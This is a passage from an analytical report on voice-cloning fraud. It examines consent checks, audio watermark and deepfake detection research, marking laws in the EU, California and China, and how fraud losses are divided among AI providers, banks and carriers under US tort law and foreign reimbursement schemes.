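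- California's SB 11 would have required companies that offer tools for making digital replicas to warn users about unlawful use. The California Assembly's analysis says users would have seen the warning before they first used the tool. The governor vetoed the bill.
- California's SB 1142 would require platforms to let users revoke access to their digital replicas, and providers to keep records that demonstrate compliance. Legislators had introduced it but hadn't passed it in either chamber.
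- New York's S 2487 would have prohibited businesses from failing to use reasonable safeguards in AI systems where this led to harm or material loss. It failed.

A warning would be no better than a tick box at stopping a fraudster. The revocation rule in SB 1142 could help a speaker who has an account and changes her mind, but it would do less for one who never learned of the clone. The New York bill was the broadest of the three, and only its summary mentions "material loss", which is what a defrauded person suffers.

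China's rules on "deep synthesis" services, in force since January 2023, require a provider whose tool edits faces or voices to prompt its users to notify the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. The provider doesn't have to confirm consent with the speaker, so a tick box might be enough. Providers must also carry out real-name checks on users, which require much more than an email address.

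Gradient Flow notes that Consumer Reports wants new legislation to ban voice-cloning products that lack basic safeguards. Such a law would have to define adequate safeguards. If it required one method of checking consent, fraudsters would study that method, and people who can't speak would need an exemption. A duty to use a reasonably effective check, with an alternative for people who can't complete it, would last longer but leave more for courts to decide.

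### What a check is worth in court

A company that matches a newly recorded statement to the uploaded sample, limits repeated attempts and acts on complaints has good evidence of reasonable care, even if a fraudster gets past the check. Negligence law doesn't require a perfect check. The company would be in a much worse position if its software recorded that the voices didn't match and made the clone anyway.

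Leaving out an inexpensive and common precaution can count as evidence of fault. Descript's check shows that the precaution is feasible, but it is harder to call it common when four of six products lacked one. The Consumer Federation of America says that phone and document checks are widely available and affordable, citing a guide from an identity-checking company. The price of these checks does not include the business lost when customers give up on them.

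The published tests may affect a company's liability. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify has known since the Consumer Reports assessment that a declaration is inadequate, because the test included the company and it didn't answer the questions. This is a fair argument in a negligence or unfairness case, where it is enough that the company should have foreseen misuse. A claim for aiding and abetting requires proof that Speechify knew about a particular fraud, which this argument wouldn't provide.

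A sham consent check may expose a provider to more liability than no check at all. The Consumer Federation of America calls Speechify's script deceptive because anyone asked to read set words aloud would assume that the software compares them with something. The argument is persuasive, but only customers see the script, not the people defrauded. The FTC would have to show that the apparent safeguard was likely to influence customers, such as those who clone their own voices and care how well the company guards against misuse.

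The consent tick box helps to show that the company didn't know the speaker had refused, and it may let the company recover money from a customer who lied. Similarly, a contract that places liability on the customer applies between the company and the customer, but it doesn't bind the speaker or the person who lost money, because neither agreed to it.

Companies that add a check now also face little risk that a federal court will treat it as an admission that they needed one before. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff generally can't use a later improvement to prove earlier negligence or a defect. She can use it to show that the improvement was feasible, but only if the company disputes this.

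A statute requiring a consent check would change the legal position more than any of these arguments. In many states, breaking a safety law can establish that the defendant was careless, if the law aims to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm she suffered. A consent law written only to protect speakers might not meet that condition for someone in Del Mastro's position. If legislators want a consent check to help the person who pays the fraudster, they should name fraud losses in the statute and let her sue for them.

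## Watermarks, labels and detection of cloned speech

A consent check happens before the software clones a voice, and it leaves nothing in the audio. Someone who later hears the voice needs another way to tell that it is synthetic and, in a lawsuit, whose model produced it. The provider can hide a signal in the speech (an audio watermark) or attach a signed record to the file. Other companies can build detectors that look for traces of synthesis without the provider's help.

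### How an audio watermark works

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduced AudioSeal, a watermarking system from Meta and the French research institute Inria. AudioSeal consists of two neural networks trained together. One of them, the generator, takes finished speech and produces a very quiet watermark of the same length, which the software adds to the speech.

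The generator has to make the watermark, δ, easy for the other network, the detector, to find, but quiet enough for the speech to cover it. This is possible because people don't notice a faint sound when a louder one occurs at the same moment and pitch. During training, the software damages the marked speech with noise, filters and compression before passing it to the detector, so the two networks learn a mark that survives such damage.

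The detector gives each of the 16,000 samples in a second of sound a score from 0 to 1. If the average score over the clip is above 0.5, the detector reports a watermark.

AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message, whose 65,536 possible values are enough to identify a provider or model version, but not one customer among millions. San Roman and colleagues tested how well it could pick a clip's source from 10,000 candidates after the audio was edited in various ways. It named the right source for 56.4% of all clips. Among the clips in which it found a watermark, it named the wrong source 11.84% of the time. They describe attribution among 1,000 candidates as almost perfect. A hosted service would therefore do better to use the watermark to confirm that its model made the speech, and then search its own logs for the customer.

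### Signed records and detectors that need no mark

Under C2PA, the main industry standard for signed metadata, the provider's software writes a record of the file's origin and edits and binds it to the file with a cryptographic signature. This record is harder to forge than a watermark, but *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) points out that the binding holds only while the file's bytes stay the same. Converting the file to another format can break it. A phone call transmits sound, not the original file, so the record never reaches the person who answers.

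The standard therefore allows a lost record to be found using either a watermark or a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the sound and looks up in a register. A hosted service could store a fingerprint of everything it generates and later check a victim's recording against the register. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, fingerprints identified more of the altered audio than watermarks did, though most of that audio was music.

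The expected number of false matches in a search is the number of clips in the register multiplied by the probability of a false match in each comparison. With 100 million clips and a probability of one in 10 million, a single search would produce about ten false matches. A service could reduce the number by searching only the clips it made in the days before the call.

Detectors that need no mark, often called passive detectors, learn from examples of real and synthetic speech. They can catch speech from a provider that doesn't mark its output, but they depend on flaws that better models may not have. San Roman and colleagues compared AudioSeal with a passive detector built for Voicebox, one of Meta's speech models. Both perfectly distinguished original recordings from Voicebox output. When the researchers passed the real recordings through software that rebuilds sound from a compressed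 description, AudioSeal's accuracy remained perfect, but the passive detector's fell to between 70% and 91% because it had partly learned to recognize that kind of processing.

People are worse than detection software at telling fake speech from real. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 participants correctly identified 71.2% of fake clips and 64.1% of real ones, while a passive detector was right 94.5% of the time. In a similar 2021 study, participants correctly identified 72.7% of the real clips. People have become more suspicious without getting better at spotting fakes, so a mother who judged only by the sound of the voice might well dismiss a genuine call from her daughter.

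### What survives a phone line

Traditional phone lines carry 8,000 samples a second, which removes all sound above 4 kHz, so a watermark survives only if enough of it lies below that limit. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested two versions of AudioSeal on 46 clips, each at three sampling rates, by converting the marked sound to 8,000 samples a second and back. The detector still read 99.9% of the message bits from the base version, but only 50.5% from the streaming version, which is no better than guessing. The base version puts most of its signal below 2 kHz, while the streaming version uses mostly 4 to 6 kHz. A provider that generates speech live during calls would naturally choose the streaming version, even though it is unsuited to traditional phone lines.

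A watermark designed for phone calls can remain verifiable after the audio is damaged. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026) describes a watermark with a telephone setting. With that setting, the software verified the mark in all 72 of the 8 kHz call recordings tested, under each of eight kinds of damage. With the ordinary setting, it verified the mark in 94.4% of the same recordings when they were undamaged and in 72.2% after one common type of compression.

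Ordinary compression is a smaller problem for the better systems. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) tested watermarks on 1,000 clips, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked speech. The detector found AudioSeal's mark in every clip after compression with MP3 or Opus, a format common in internet calls, and in 81.7% of clips after simulated room echo.

The results were very different for neural codecs, which use a neural network to compress speech and then rebuild it. After any of four newer codecs, the detector found AudioSeal's mark in only 0.9% to 2.2% of clips, about the rate at which it flags unmarked speech. O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow*, found similar results with five watermarks and 200 clips. Four of the five marks survived MP3 and Opus in every clip, but after any of four low-bitrate neural codecs,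 no mark was detectable in more than 44% of clips, and AudioSeal's was detectable in at most 1%. The speech still sounded good, because codecs mostly discard what listeners don't notice, and that includes most of an inaudible mark.

Training a watermark to survive neural codecs helps, but can leave it less robust to other processing. Juvela's own watermark, trained on two of those four codecs, was detectable in 63% to 84% of clips across all four. After a filter removed everything above 4 kHz, roughly as a phone line does, it was detectable in 69.4% of clips, compared with 100% for AudioSeal. Chernin and Fetaya (2026) report in *CRAW* that a newer watermark withstands neural codecs better than earlier systems, so the weakness to codecs may shrink.

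Re-recording matters when a fraudster plays a clone through a speaker into a phone, or when the person who answers records the call with a second device. In *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) played watermarked clips through a loudspeaker and recorded them again. At half a metre, only two of nine watermarks kept their messages, while the messages in the other seven became nearly random. At 2.5 metres or more, most messages were unreadable. The exact figures are unreliable because each watermark was tested on only five clips, but the drop is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

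Passive detectors have similar trouble. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that detectors make more errors on heavily compressed sound, and that some codecs mainly cause them to mistake real speech for fake. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), from a company that sells a detector, collects results from other tests. On speech played through loudspeakers and re-recorded, several detectors had equal error rates of 38% to 56%. The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real speech, and guessing gives 50%. The best of eight commercial detectors was right on 89% of audio that had circulated in 2024.

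Few results are available for current commercial detectors on phone audio. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), from the same company, reports that the testing firm Podonos has prepared phone-line versions of 4,524 clips but hasn't yet published results for them.

### False alarms across millions of calls

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if it screens calls that are nearly all genuine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carrier screens 10 million calls a day, that 100 of them contain a cloned voice used for fraud, and that the detector catches 95% of those. The share of alarms that are correct is

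p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of calls with a cloned voice (here 1 in 100,000), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Cloned calls flagged | Genuine calls flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

At the 1% false-alarm rate that researchers often use in tests, about a thousand people would receive a mistaken warning for every person who received a correct one. Most people would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Screening only calls from unknown numbers would lower the ratio of mistaken to correct warnings, but probably not by a factor of a thousand.

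It is also hard to prove that a detector is good enough for this. AudioSeal's detector raised no false alarms on the 46 unmarked clips that Kazempourradi and colleagues used, but with so few clips, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7.7%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.001%, a tester would need about 300,000 unmarked clips with no false alarms.

A carrier would also need a detector for every provider's watermark. *VoxWatermark* (Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a general detector trained on six kinds of watermark. On a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, it scored 88% on speech like its training data and about 63% on new data with three kinds of watermark that weren't in its training data.

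### A warning and a piece of evidence

Analysing one recording after a fraud is a much easier problem, because the recording is already suspicious. Suppose the police have a voicemail and think it equally likely to be a clone or a human mimic. If the same detector, which catches 95% of clones and raises false alarms on 1% of real speech, flags the voicemail, the probability that it is a clone rises to about 99%.

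Identifying the right provider takes more care. If the police tested the recording against the watermarks of 50 providers and each detector had an independent 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false match would be about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). They could reduce this risk by also requiring the hidden message to match one the provider uses. Even then, unmarked audio could match a given 16-bit message by chance about once in 65,536 tries.

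For the person who answers the phone, a warning that the voice may be synthetic is more valuable than attribution, because it may save her money. Attribution matters more for a claim against the provider, because the warning doesn't identify a company. A watermark that names the provider could link the loss to a particular tool, and the plaintiff would then know whose logs to demand.

A claimant first needs a recording. The voicemail in Florida law officer Steve Moser's voice would be suitable evidence, but Deborah Del Mastro heard only a few seconds of sobbing on a live call. In a US federal court, the claimant would also have to show that the detection method is reliable, and judges often ask about its known error rate. The studies above provide useful figures for AudioSeal on narrowband sound, but not for most commercial watermarks, whose owners have published much less.

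### The FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge

The FTC ran a public competition for ways to prevent harm from voice cloning and named four winners in April 2024. *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024), by the FTC's technology staff, groups possible measures by whether they work before a clone reaches anyone, during a call, or afterwards on a recording. It concludes that there is "no silver bullet".

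AI Detect, from David Przygoda and Carol Espy-Wilson, uses software to distinguish real from synthetic voices. Pindrop, the voice-security company that analysed the fake Biden calls, won recognition for detecting clones in real time. Both can mistakenly flag real voices as cloned.

DeFake, from Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis, adds small distortions to a person's recordings before she posts them, so that cloning software copies her voice badly. It protects only the recordings she has treated, so a scammer could still use a relative's old birthday video. OriginStory, from a team at Arizona State University, is a microphone that uses extra sensors to confirm that a living person is speaking and then marks the recording as human.

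None of the four needs cooperation from a voice-cloning provider, so they could work against open-weight models, but they leave the effort and cost to other people. The FTC post still warned that companies releasing tools open to misuse could in some circumstances be liable for assisting illegal activity if they had no guardrails. The agency wrote that before it shelved its supplier clause.

Two later papers adapt OriginStory's approach of marking genuine speech for use in phone calls. *CallShield* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) hides an authentication code in live speech, using a secret key that two people have shared beforehand. Authentication succeeded more than 99% of the time on clean audio but took 63 seconds on average. In *Ultrasound Watermark* (Hao, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the caller's phone senses mouth movements with ultrasound and marks the speech to match. On one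 standard phone codec, the detector accepted 98% of genuine speech but had a false-alarm rate of 19%. With heavier compression, it accepted less than a tenth of genuine speech.

Both systems require the two people on the call to have installed the same software. They would suit a company whose finance staff take payment instructions by phone. They would help Del Mastro less, because a missing code proves nothing when the caller says he has kidnapped the daughter and is using his own phone.

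### Marking laws in the EU, California and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output so that machines can read and detect the mark. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that the Digital Omnibus, the amending law in force since July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. They add that the Act specifies no technique or threshold. A provider could therefore argue that a mark which survives MP3 compression but not a neural codec is as robust as current technology allows, though *CRAW* and similar work will make that argument harder to sustain.

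The Act also requires professional users of AI to disclose that any deepfakes they make are artificial, a rule that honest advertisers may follow but fraudsters will not.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in audio, images and video that gives the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free public tool for checking whether a file came from their system. The legislature moved the start date from January to August 2026 and added duties for other businesses. From 2027, large social media and messaging platforms must look for these disclosures and show them to users, but this duty doesn't cover ordinary phone calls.

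China's labelling measures require both a hidden label in the file's metadata, which identifies the service, and an audible one. They also encourage watermarks. The audible label is a spoken notice or a distinctive sound at the start, end or middle of the clip. Of the three laws, only this one could expose a fake distress call as it happens, because the victim could hear the label. The measures prohibit removing the label, but a fraudster can still cut a notice off the end of a clip. A customer who accepts responsibility for labelling the clip can also ask for a version without the audible label. The service must then keep a log for at least six months, which may be more useful than the label for tracing a fraud.

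| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act | China's labelling measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must mark | Providers of systems that generate synthetic content | Makers of systems with over 1 million monthly users | Companies offering generation services to the public |
| What they must add | A machine-readable mark | A hidden disclosure, and a visible or audible one if the user wants it | A hidden label and, for cloned voices, an audible one |
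| Open-weight models | No open-source exemption, but bare model files may not count as a "system" | Covered above the user threshold; from 2027, download sites may not knowingly offer systems that don't add the disclosure | Probably outside, unless a company runs the model as a public service |
| Start | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for existing systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (the lower for small companies) | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately | No separate fine; regulators apply other laws |

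The laws are poorly suited to open-weight models, because users can delete a watermarking step as easily as a consent check. Some developers instead try to train the model so that its output always carries a mark. According to O'Reilly and colleagues, such marks have the same weaknesses as the watermarks they are based on.

California's rule for download sites is probably the strictest for open models, since it applies to a business that can still refuse a file.

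### Whether obeying a marking law protects the provider

None of these marking laws gives a compliant provider immunity from private claims by fraud victims. In American negligence law, obeying a statute is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can still find that a careful provider would have done more. A hidden mark also doesn't stop a fraudster from cloning a voice, so it is a weak defense against a claim that the provider never checked for consent.

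A provider's breach of a marking law wouldn't necessarily help the victim either. Only government lawyers can enforce California's Act, and the AI Act gives a defrauded person no right to compensation. A victim who relied on the breach as evidence of negligence would have to show that it caused her loss. An inaudible mark would not have helped Del Mastro, whose phone could not read it.

A fraud victim might argue that the lack of a watermark deprived her of proof that a provider's model was used. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law allowed as an alternative. Nobody saw what happened. California's Supreme Court made the owners prove that the lack of a lifeguard hadn't caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. The victim could ask a court to make a provider that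 unlawfully left out the watermark prove that its model wasn't involved. This would stretch *Haft*, because the family in that case knew which motel to sue, and she would need some other reason to suspect that provider.

### Whether a mark invites lawsuits

A mark that identifies the provider makes that provider easier to sue, because the company can no longer argue that nobody knows whose software the fraudster used. Without a marking law, a company that reliably marks its generated speech takes on a risk that a less careful competitor avoids. A legal duty to mark speech reduces that disadvantage, but only among companies that obey it.

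A watermark can also protect the provider, because a service that marks all its output can argue that an unmarked recording came from somewhere else. That argument is fairly strong if the watermark is known to survive phone lines, but weak if the recording might have passed through a neural codec.

A company can also dispute a mark that does appear. Sedaghati and colleagues warn that a forger could add a watermark to genuine speech to frame an innocent user. A forger could presumably frame a provider the same way. San Roman and colleagues found that attacks on AudioSeal worked far better when the attacker had the detector, and they recommend keeping it secret. But a plaintiff's expert would want to examine the detector, so a court might have to allow this under a confidentiality order.

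California's public checking tool could affect what the provider knows. Suppose a victim uploads a voicemail and the tool confirms that the provider's model made it. The provider must not keep the upload longer than it needs to, and the tool must not reveal personal information about the customer, so the provider might not learn of the fraud from the upload alone. If the victim then sends the result and the identifier to the provider's abuse team, and the provider has kept its logs, it can match the report to an account. It would then find it hard to deny knowing about that customer.

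A watermark adds less risk for an open-weight publisher, because the publisher has no customer account to match it to. If another company ran the model as a hosted service without adding its own watermark, the publisher's watermark could lead the victim to sue the wrong company.

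## Dividing the loss among providers, platforms, carriers and banks

A fraud victim who manages to trace the clone may find more than one company at fault. The cloning service may have skipped a consent check, the carrier may have connected a call from a false number, and the bank may have sent an unusual payment without questioning it. In the United States, a court would have to divide the loss among them. Britain and a few other places have rules that require banks, and sometimes other companies, to refund scam losses without a lawsuit.

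### How a court splits the loss

Most states use comparative fault. The jury assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault, and the plaintiff's own percentage reduces her award. In California she can recover something even if she was mostly to blame, but in Texas she recovers nothing if her share is above 50%. A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, still reject a negligence claim if the plaintiff was careless at all. A plaintiff's carelessness usually doesn't reduce damages for intentional fraud, so a provider that knowingly helped the fraudster would struggle to get a reduction.

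Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect the whole award from any one liable defendant. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage. The fraudster will often have the largest percentage and will seldom pay it, so the companies bear his share under joint and several liability, while the victim bears it under proportionate liability.

In 1986 California's voters abolished joint liability for distress and other non-economic harm but kept it for economic loss, which includes stolen money. In Texas a defendant generally pays only its own percentage of the damages unless that percentage is above 50%. The Texas statute also expressly lets a defendant ask the jury to assign a share of the responsibility to an unknown criminal, and that share could be most of it.

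Florida also has proportionate liability, but its courts treat the absent criminal differently. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), an unknown attacker had shot a man in a Walmart car park. The state's Supreme Court refused to let the store and the site's owner reduce their liability by blaming the gunman, because they had failed in their duty to protect customers from such attacks. The result is similar under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, where the jury assigns the criminal a share of the fault, but a defendant that failed to protect the plaintiff from that specific risk must pay that share as well as its own. This reasoning suits a claim that a voice-cloning provider omitted a consent check.

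A company that pays more than its share can seek contribution, meaning repayment of the excess by the other liable parties. It can't get contribution from a party that was never liable to the plaintiff, so if payment law protects the bank from the victim's claim, it normally protects the bank from the provider's claim too. In California, a company that settles in good faith is also protected from contribution claims, and the remaining defendants get credit only for what it paid. A bank that settles early for a small sum can therefore leave the provider with most of the loss.

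### Contract terms and who they bind

Cloning services commonly require customers to promise that they have the speaker's permission and to cover the company's losses if their use of the service leads to a claim (an indemnity). The terms often also cap what the company owes, for instance at the fees the customer has paid. A fraudster who accepts these terms owes the provider the indemnity, but the provider is no more likely than the victim to collect from him.

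None of this normally binds the defrauded person, and neither does an open-weight licence. The Apache 2.0 licence on Qwen3-TTS disclaims liability to the people who use the software, so a mother who has never downloaded it gives up no claims. If she had an account with the cloning service used in the fraud, the company could argue that its terms of service require her to take the dispute to private arbitration, though a court might think it unreasonable to apply them to a call from a stranger.

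Indemnities work better between businesses. A developer that licenses its model to a hosting company can require the host to check consent and to pay for any claims. If a court holds both jointly liable, the victim can still collect from the developer. The developer then has to recover the money from the host, and can get only as much as the host's assets and insurance will cover.

Banks are in a different position because the victim is usually their customer and has signed an account agreement. Federal law stops a bank from using that agreement to take away her statutory refund rights, but those rights rarely cover a payment she made herself.

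### Why US law seldom refunds an authorized payment

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits a consumer's loss when someone else moves money out of her account without authority, to as little as $50 if she reports it quickly. It defines an unauthorized transfer as one initiated by "a person other than the consumer". If a fraudster frightens a mother into revealing a passcode and sends the money himself, the bank generally has to refund her, but the Act gives her no refund if he frightens her into sending it, because she has then authorized the payment.

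Most bank wires come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. A customer who authorized the order bears the loss, whatever her reason for giving it. The recipient's bank can rely on the account number even if the name is wrong, unless it knows about the mismatch. In *Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025), fraudsters tricked a company into paying about $559,000 into an account in another name. The credit union's software flagged name mismatches, but nobody routinely read the reports. The federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states overturned the award against the credit union because the credit union lacked actual knowledge of the mismatch.

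Federal rules generally let consumers who send money abroad cancel within 30 minutes of paying, as long as the recipient hasn't collected the money. Deborah Del Mastro probably had that right each time she wired money to Mexico, but the man kept her on the phone for five hours.

Much US scam money leaves by routes with weak refund rights. AARP's *New FBI Report* (2026) cites FTC figures for 2025 of more than $4 billion lost through bank transfers or cryptocurrency, compared with $736.9 million through credit cards and payment apps. The Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, a 2024 bill that Congress didn't pass, would have extended refunds to payments that consumers are tricked into making and shared the cost between the sending and receiving banks.

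### Britain's reimbursement rules

In Britain, a scam that tricks the victim into making a payment is called an authorised push payment (APP) scam. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to refund most of these payments. The rules, set out in the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), protect individuals, very small businesses and charities that pay by Faster Payments or CHAPS, the country's two main systems for transfers between banks.

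The victim's bank pays the refund, normally within five business days, and then collects half from the bank that received the money. The victim's bank must refund up to £85,000 per claim, but may deduct an excess of up to £100. If it waives the excess, it bears that cost itself, because the other bank's half is still calculated as though £100 had been deducted.

A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, meaning the customer showed "a significant degree of carelessness", for instance by ignoring a specific warning about the payment. The bank has to prove this. It can't use the negligence exception or the excess against a customer whose vulnerability contributed to the fraud. Vulnerability can be temporary, so a parent who thinks a kidnapper has her child might qualify.

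The rules don't cover payments abroad, so they would not have covered Del Mastro's wires to Mexico. They also don't cover card payments, or money that the victim first moves to her own cryptocurrency account and then sends to the fraudster.

Victims got back 88% of the losses covered by the scheme, or £316 million, in the 18 months to March 2026, and banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that victims got back 65% of their losses in the first half of 2026 across a wider range of payments, including international ones and those by larger companies.

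How much fraud the scheme has prevented is less certain. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that losses over Faster Payments were about 21% lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The rules applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had no unaffected group for comparison. Losses fell most at the firms that previously had the highest fraud rates, which is consistent with the new costs having made them act, although firms tend to improve after an unusually bad year anyway.

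The banks' trade association, UK Finance, reported that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025. Much of its disagreement with Frontier arises because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when the victim pays, and victims of investment scams may not notice for months. Late reporting is a weaker explanation for the further 22% rise in losses in the first half of 2026, because purchase scams made up 69% of those cases and buyers find out fairly soon when goods don't arrive. Part of the rise may be in payments that the scheme doesn't cover, since the regulator's claim numbers were fairly steady in early 2026.

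The regulator has seen no sign that guaranteed refunds have made people careless, which critics had warned would happen. But only 24% of consumers knew about the policy, so it has had little chance to affect their behaviour.

In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the regulator promised to consult before the end of 2026 on making banks apply the rules more consistently. Frontier had found that refund rates ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, though differences in record-keeping explain some of the variation.

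### Singapore, Australia and the European Union

Singapore's framework took effect on 16 December 2024 and covers banks, some other payment firms, and mobile operators, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Shared Responsibility Framework for FIs, Telcos and Consumers for Phishing Scams*. It uses a "waterfall" in which the bank is expected to pay if it failed in one of its listed duties. If the bank met its duties but the mobile operator failed in one, such as filtering scam texts, the operator is expected to pay. IMDA, the telecoms regulator, says customers get nothing under the framework if both met their duties.

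A call in a relative's cloned voice would not qualify under Singapore's framework, because the scammer has to pose as an organization that serves people in Singapore. The framework also covers only "unauthorised transactions arising from phishing scams" (IMDA, *Shared Responsibility Framework for Phishing Scams*, 2023). Singapore doesn't appear to have published total payouts.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers more kinds of company. In May 2026 the government designated banks, telecoms companies and key digital platforms as the first regulated sectors (Australian Treasury (2026)). Most duties are due to start on 31 March 2027, so there are no results yet. *Consulting on industry codes and rules to protect consumers from scams* (2025) described a draft designation that defined the platforms as social media, search engines and instant messaging services. A single complaints body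 will handle disputes with all three sectors, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) lists penalties of up to A$50 million per breach and a right for victims to sue for damages. The draft rules would also require refunds of verified losses below A$3,000 without a full investigation.

The EU provisionally agreed new payment rules in November 2025. A payment firm will have to refund the full amount when a scammer poses as one of its staff, provided the customer reports the fraud to the firm and the police. Online platforms will be liable to payment firms that have refunded customers if the platforms were told about the fraudulent content and did not remove it (European Parliament's *Payment services deal*). Neither rule fits a scam call to a mother in her daughter's cloned voice. Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026) describes a broader duty to refund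 APP scams where the payment firm lacked adequate fraud prevention, which might help her.

A European Parliament committee approved the revised EU payment services rules on 5 May 2026, according to MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026). Ecovis expects them to apply about 21 months after official publication.

| | Who may have to pay | How they divide the loss | Main limits | Status |
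| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | The victim's bank and the recipient's bank | Half each | £85,000 per claim; domestic transfers only | In force since October 2024 |
| Singapore | Banks, then mobile operators | The first in line that failed in a duty pays | Only phishing payments the customer didn't authorize | In force since December 2024 |
| Australia | Banks, telecoms companies, key digital platforms | Depends on who broke a duty | Automatic refunds below A$3,000 are only a proposal | Most duties start in March 2027 |
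| EU | Payment firms, and platforms that ignore reports | The payment firm refunds and can recover from the platform | The full refund covers scammers posing as the payment firm | Committee approval in May 2026 |

None of the four assigns a share of the loss to a company because it builds, hosts or publishes an AI model. The EU text comes closest because, according to PwC Legal, it also affects hosting services. A hosted cloning service might count as one because it stores customers' recordings, but the platform rule concerns fraudulent content that stays online after it is reported, and a phone call leaves no content online. A company such as Meta could have to pay because it runs a social media platform, regardless of how its voice models are used. Australia could designate AI providers later, since the government describes the sectors on its current list as only the first.

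### A $20,000 fraud under three systems

Suppose a mother sends $20,000 from her bank account after hearing her daughter's cloned voice beg for bail money. The fraudster disappears, but the mother can prove which hosted service made the voice, and a court finds that service, her bank and the phone carrier all liable. Assuming all three are liable favors the mother, because US payment law would often protect the bank.

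In this example, the jury also assigns 60% of the fault to the fraudster, 15% to the cloning service, 10% to the bank, 5% to the carrier and 10% to the mother. These shares are invented.

Under joint liability, the mother loses 10% for her own fault and can collect the other $18,000 from any of the three companies. The companies then divide that amount through contribution in the ratio 15 to 10 to 5, so the service ends up paying $9,000, the bank $6,000 and the carrier $3,000. Under proportionate liability, each company pays only its own percentage of the $20,000, and she recovers $6,000. If the court follows Florida and leaves the fraudster out of the apportionment, the remaining 40 points are scaled up to total 100%. Her own share then rises from 10% to 25%, and she recovers $15,000.

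At an assumed rate of $1.33 to the pound, her loss is about £15,000. If she pays by domestic transfer and her bank charges the full £100 excess, she gets £14,900 back under the UK scheme, and each bank bears £7,450.

| Who bears the loss | Joint liability | Proportionate, fraudster counted | Proportionate, fraudster left out | UK scheme (rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother | $2,000 | $14,000 | $5,000 | $130 |
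| Cloning service | $9,000 | $3,000 | $7,500 | $0 |
| Mother's bank | $6,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $9,935 |
| Recipient's bank | $0 | $0 | $0 | $9,935 |
| Phone carrier | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,500 | $0 |

The service pays three times as much in the first column as in the second, although the jury assigned it 15% of the fault in both. If it were the only company able to pay, joint liability would cost it the full $18,000. Under the UK scheme it pays nothing, and the mother gets her money within days without having to know that the voice was a clone.

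The UK result depends heavily on how she pays. If she sent the same money abroad, the scheme would not entitle her to a refund.

### Charging whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing a loss on the party that can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the loss it prevents, including ones that a judge would never think of. Nobody has to prove that it was careless. For fraud, a fair comparison between parties would use

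net saving = loss prevented − loss that moves elsewhere − cost of the precaution

where the cost includes the trouble caused to honest customers.

Of the three, good figures exist only for banks. Frontier estimated that the UK scheme cost payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year for prevention and claims handling. Losses fell by £73 million, leaving a saving of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier then added £18 million for scams that victims probably hadn't reported yet, and subtracted the £39 million rise in APP scams that send money abroad, as if the scheme had caused all of it. The result was between −£4 million and £8 million. Frontier still considers a positive result likely, because fraud might have grown without the scheme. The case for charging banks is therefore reasonable but not overwhelming.

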